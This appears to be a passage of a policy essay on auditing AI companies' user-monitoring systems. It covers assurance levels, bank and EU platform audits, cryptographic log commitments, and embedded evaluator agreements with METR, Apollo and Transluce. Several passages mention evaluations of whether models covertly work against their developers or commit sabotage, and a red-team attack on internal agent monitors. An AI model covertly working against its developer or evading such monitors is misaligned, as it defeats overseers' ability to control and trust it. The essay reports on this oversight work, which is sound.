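In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, set out a general design for audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a short audit of a particular system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. It includes deliberate misuse among the risks to audit, so the scheme would cover a usage monitoring pipeline.

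The levels would help readers because a company can truthfully say it was audited whether the auditors spent a week reading documents or a year examining its logs. The hypothetical audit above would rank fairly high on access but not on resistance to deception, since a dishonest company could alter its server records before handing them over.

Bank examiners have much more power. American regulators station them at the largest banks, where they read internal documents, question staff and can order changes. Banks pay for this through fees but can't choose their examiners or send them away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited these examiners as a precedent when he committed the company to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's.

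Bank examiners' findings are secret by law, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows the drawback of this secrecy. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times the average of its peers, and depositors knew of none of them. Secrecy can be sensible in banking because a bad rating might start a run, but a poor recall figure is unlikely to do the same to a chatbot company. The case also shows that an auditor can find a problem and still achieve little if nobody makes the company fix it.

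Under the EU's Digital Services Act, each very large platform or search engine chooses and pays a private firm to audit it every year. The firm can't charge a fee that depends on the result or audit the same service for more than ten years in a row. It gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations and must justify any it rejects.

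Researchers and campaign groups criticised the first reports, which came out in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did much of the auditing. Because the Act is vague about what counts as adequate, auditors often relied on the companies' own definitions and benchmarks, and two firms could judge the same duty by different tests. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, which were the ones readers most wanted to know about. Many checks showed that a company had a process but not that the process worked.

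That last weakness matters for monitoring because an auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had reported an indicator of accuracy for 2024 could have said yes, citing its 42% improvement. An auditor who had to recalculate that figure would also have learned the baseline.

### Checking claims without seeing the data

Companies can prove some claims about their monitoring with cryptography, which reduces how much an auditor has to see or take on trust. The simplest tool is a commitment. A company takes a file *m*, joins a random string *r* to the end of it, and publishes

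*c* = *H*(*m* ‖ *r*)

Here *H* is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code, and ‖ means "joined to". Anyone who later receives *m* and *r* can recalculate *c* and confirm that nobody has changed the file. The random string prevents guessing. If a company committed to its threshold by hashing "0.80" alone, an abuser could hash every number from 0.01 to 1.00 and see which one matched.

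A company could make a cryptographic commitment to its monitoring log every night. If it later deleted an embarrassing flag, the auditor's recalculated hash would not match the original. By arranging the hashes in a tree, the company could also prove that a single record belongs to the log without revealing the others. For a log of 10 billion records, the proof would need only about 34 hashes.

However, a commitment shows only that a log is unaltered, not that it is complete. The exchanges on Anthropic's contractor platforms produced no flags in any log, so every nightly commitment would have passed verification. An auditor would have had to compare the log with the server records to find the omission.

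A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular classifier gave a particular score without revealing the classifier or the conversation. Producing one takes much more computation than running the classifier, so a company could probably produce proofs for a sample of exchanges but not for all its traffic.

Sealed processing, described in the previous section, would be a good way to compare several companies' classifiers on the same hidden tests. The auditor could load its secret test cases into the sealed area, the company could load its classifier, and only the number of cases caught would come out. This would prevent the company from tuning its classifier to the tests and the auditor from leaking the classifier. It wouldn't measure how long reviewers take to read a flag or how often they dismiss a correct one.

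### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto their publications. Anthropic can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

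OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, and delaying publication.

| Assessor and company | What it examines | Staff and time | What it may publish | What the company may remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up research, and the risks of that | Equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks | Its own conclusions, and whether redactions affected them | Any non-public information, in the November 2026 reports |
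| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people, four months | Two reports, including what it could not assess | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of monitors is planned | Not checked | Under OpenAI's general terms | Confidential information |
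| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | A report on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Not checked | Findings as the work goes on | Confidential information |

None of the assessments in the table covers the monitoring of users. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as limiting its first phase to "models during training and internal use". The monitors that METR plans to test at OpenAI watch for misbehaviour by models. Anthropic's agreement with the consulting company Accenture comes closest to covering user monitoring, because it includes testing the safeguards on Anthropic's models. That testing could extend to the classifiers that block dangerous requests, but *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*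 (Anthropic, 2026) does not mention bans, referrals or human review of flags.

The same methods would work on a usage monitoring pipeline. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that assessors should examine a company's models and also its procedures, including whether its monitors cover every deployment.

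Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also gone through the same assessment at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk from AI agents that the companies themselves used. METR wrote private reports before the public one, and each company approved the non-public information that METR disclosed about it. A similar assessment of usage monitoring could compare companies by one set of definitions, which isn't possible from their own publications.

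Some of the OpenAI terms would limit what such an audit could publish. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a reviewer told an auditor that her team closed flags unread on busy nights. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and the logs were unclear, the auditor could report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited the audit's conclusions.

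OpenAI also decides whether Transluce gets any access beyond what they first agreed. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected the results. That is a useful safeguard, because readers would learn something from a refusal to hand over the server logs. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body that can put pressure on management will see them unredacted.

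Mowshowitz, cited earlier as thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

### What can a reviewer change?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence so far of what an outside reader achieves. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a Claude model automating research, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and crude to support much of a conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including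 its own tests of the model.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, and wrote a second version of its review to match the revision. The rating stayed the same, but readers learned that the published support for it was weak. An auditor of a monitoring system might similarly agree that recall was probably high but find that the company's test didn't show it.

A reviewer who sees a document with and without its redactions can also judge the redactions. METR had drafts of both versions for its first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a later report, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the report's public version. It also got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) discussed the redactions as well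 as the report's argument.

Such comparisons can reveal that the public text is more confident than the private one. Anthropic's August report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but readers would have pictured a figure further below two. A company that described a recall of 89.7% as "around 90%" and one of 90.2% as "over 90%" could mislead people just as easily.

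The August report also contains a redaction that no outside reviewer seems to have got reversed. Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model compare a draft with internal documents. According to the model's review, the company had completely removed one of the incidents most informative about how its models behave, although it could have described the incident more generally. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair but still left the incident out. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the review, but readers still don't know what happened in the incident.

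Redaction was much heavier in November. METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is about the best a reviewer can do under such terms, since readers can at least see where the argument rests on evidence they aren't allowed to read.

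Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason to hide how a company trains its models, but it hardly applies to error rates or to how long a flag waits for a reviewer. An audit of monitoring should therefore need far fewer redactions, and a company that wanted to remove its recall figure would need a different reason.

### Can the public trust the auditor?

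The most common complaint about confidential audits is that companies choose their own auditors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can revoke its access.

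METR's record is better than this criticism suggests. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR found Anthropic's February evidence inadequate, and in November it thought the company's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, although Anthropic said they had not. A reviewer under Anthropic's control would probably not have written either finding. But one auditor's good conduct doesn't ensure that others will behave as well, and a company that dislikes its reviews can choose a more agreeable auditor.

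Accenture is a harder case because Anthropic announced a commercial partnership with it in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Anthropic wants evaluators who aren't financially dependent on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one partner, but the people testing Claude's safeguards would work for a company that profits when its clients buy Claude. A regulator could remove much of this problem by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers, which is roughly how bank supervision works.

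Readers may also assume an audit covered more than it did. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state at the top that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and that their review was fairly lightweight. They also disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. These disclosures are honest, but a headline saying that Anthropic's risk report had "passed independent review" would omit them. Companies could also profit from this kind of misunderstanding by advertising a monitor as audited when the auditor had tested only the public chatbot.

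False assurance from an audit could do harm if it led a regulator to stop asking questions. The risk is lower when the auditor's opinion lists the products tested and gives the results as numbers, because a finding that monitoring caught 85% of 300 planted cases is hard to exaggerate.

A large developer can afford an audit like the hypothetical one. METR's eleven-week assessment took about half a person-year of work and some fifteen interviews. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up evaluation. A small company that offers a chatbot built on someone else's model couldn't pay for much of this. It could reasonably rely on an audit of the developer's monitor, though, if that monitor also scanned the small company's traffic.

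The shortage of settled methods may be a bigger obstacle than money. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people talk about auditing as if the science were further along than it is. She argues that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could simply confirm or refute, and that researchers can't develop good standards if they have to rely on opaque judgments. She therefore wants the evidence itself to be public.

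Cotra is writing about the risk of people losing control of AI systems, which nobody has an agreed way to measure. Usage monitoring is easier to measure because recall, precision and coverage have clear definitions once someone decides what counts as abuse, and two competent auditors with the same test cases should get similar answers. Her argument still applies to cross-conversation detection, because researchers have barely begun to agree on how to test it. If every audit of those methods stayed confidential, auditors couldn't learn from each other's mistakes.

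Outsiders, including some parliaments, also have no way to check a confidential auditor's work. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the basis for its redactions in METR's report. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

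Voluntary audits leave that trade-off to the company. A law could let a regulator or a second auditor see everything the first auditor saw, as EU regulators can with the reports that very large platforms must publish. Publishing some figures every year would be a cheaper check, because outsiders could notice if an auditor praised a monitor while successful appeals against its bans were rising sharply.

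Giving more people access creates more places to steal from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had accidentally exposed. They failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. An auditor that held details of the thresholds and blind spots of several companies' monitors would be a much more attractive target. An auditor can reduce this risk by working on each company's own equipment, as Transluce will at OpenAI, and by keeping only its conclusions.

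### Questions an audit can't settle

An auditor can establish whether a company follows its own rule for when to call the police, but not whether the rule is right. The argument after the Tumbler Ridge shooting was about OpenAI's rule. OpenAI says its staff applied the rule then in force when they decided not to report the attacker, so an auditor might well have marked that decision as correct.

An audit can still inform that argument. In the earlier hypothetical, a company considered reporting 400 users to the police and reported 20. An auditor could apply a looser rule to the same 400 files and find that it would have produced, say, 150 referrals. But the auditor could not determine whether the chance of stopping an attack would justify giving the police the names of another 130 people, most of whom are probably harmless. Legislators, or at least a regulator who answers to them, are better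 placed to decide that, and they should do it in public.

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more abusers but also flags more innocent people. An auditor can measure how many more innocent people are flagged for each extra abuser caught, but someone else has to decide how many is too many. Testing also can't settle how long to keep conversations or whether to let a business customer opt out of storage, because those decisions trade privacy against detection. An auditor who calls a monitor "adequate" has implicitly made some of these choices, which is another reason to ask auditors for measurements and to publish the standard they apply.
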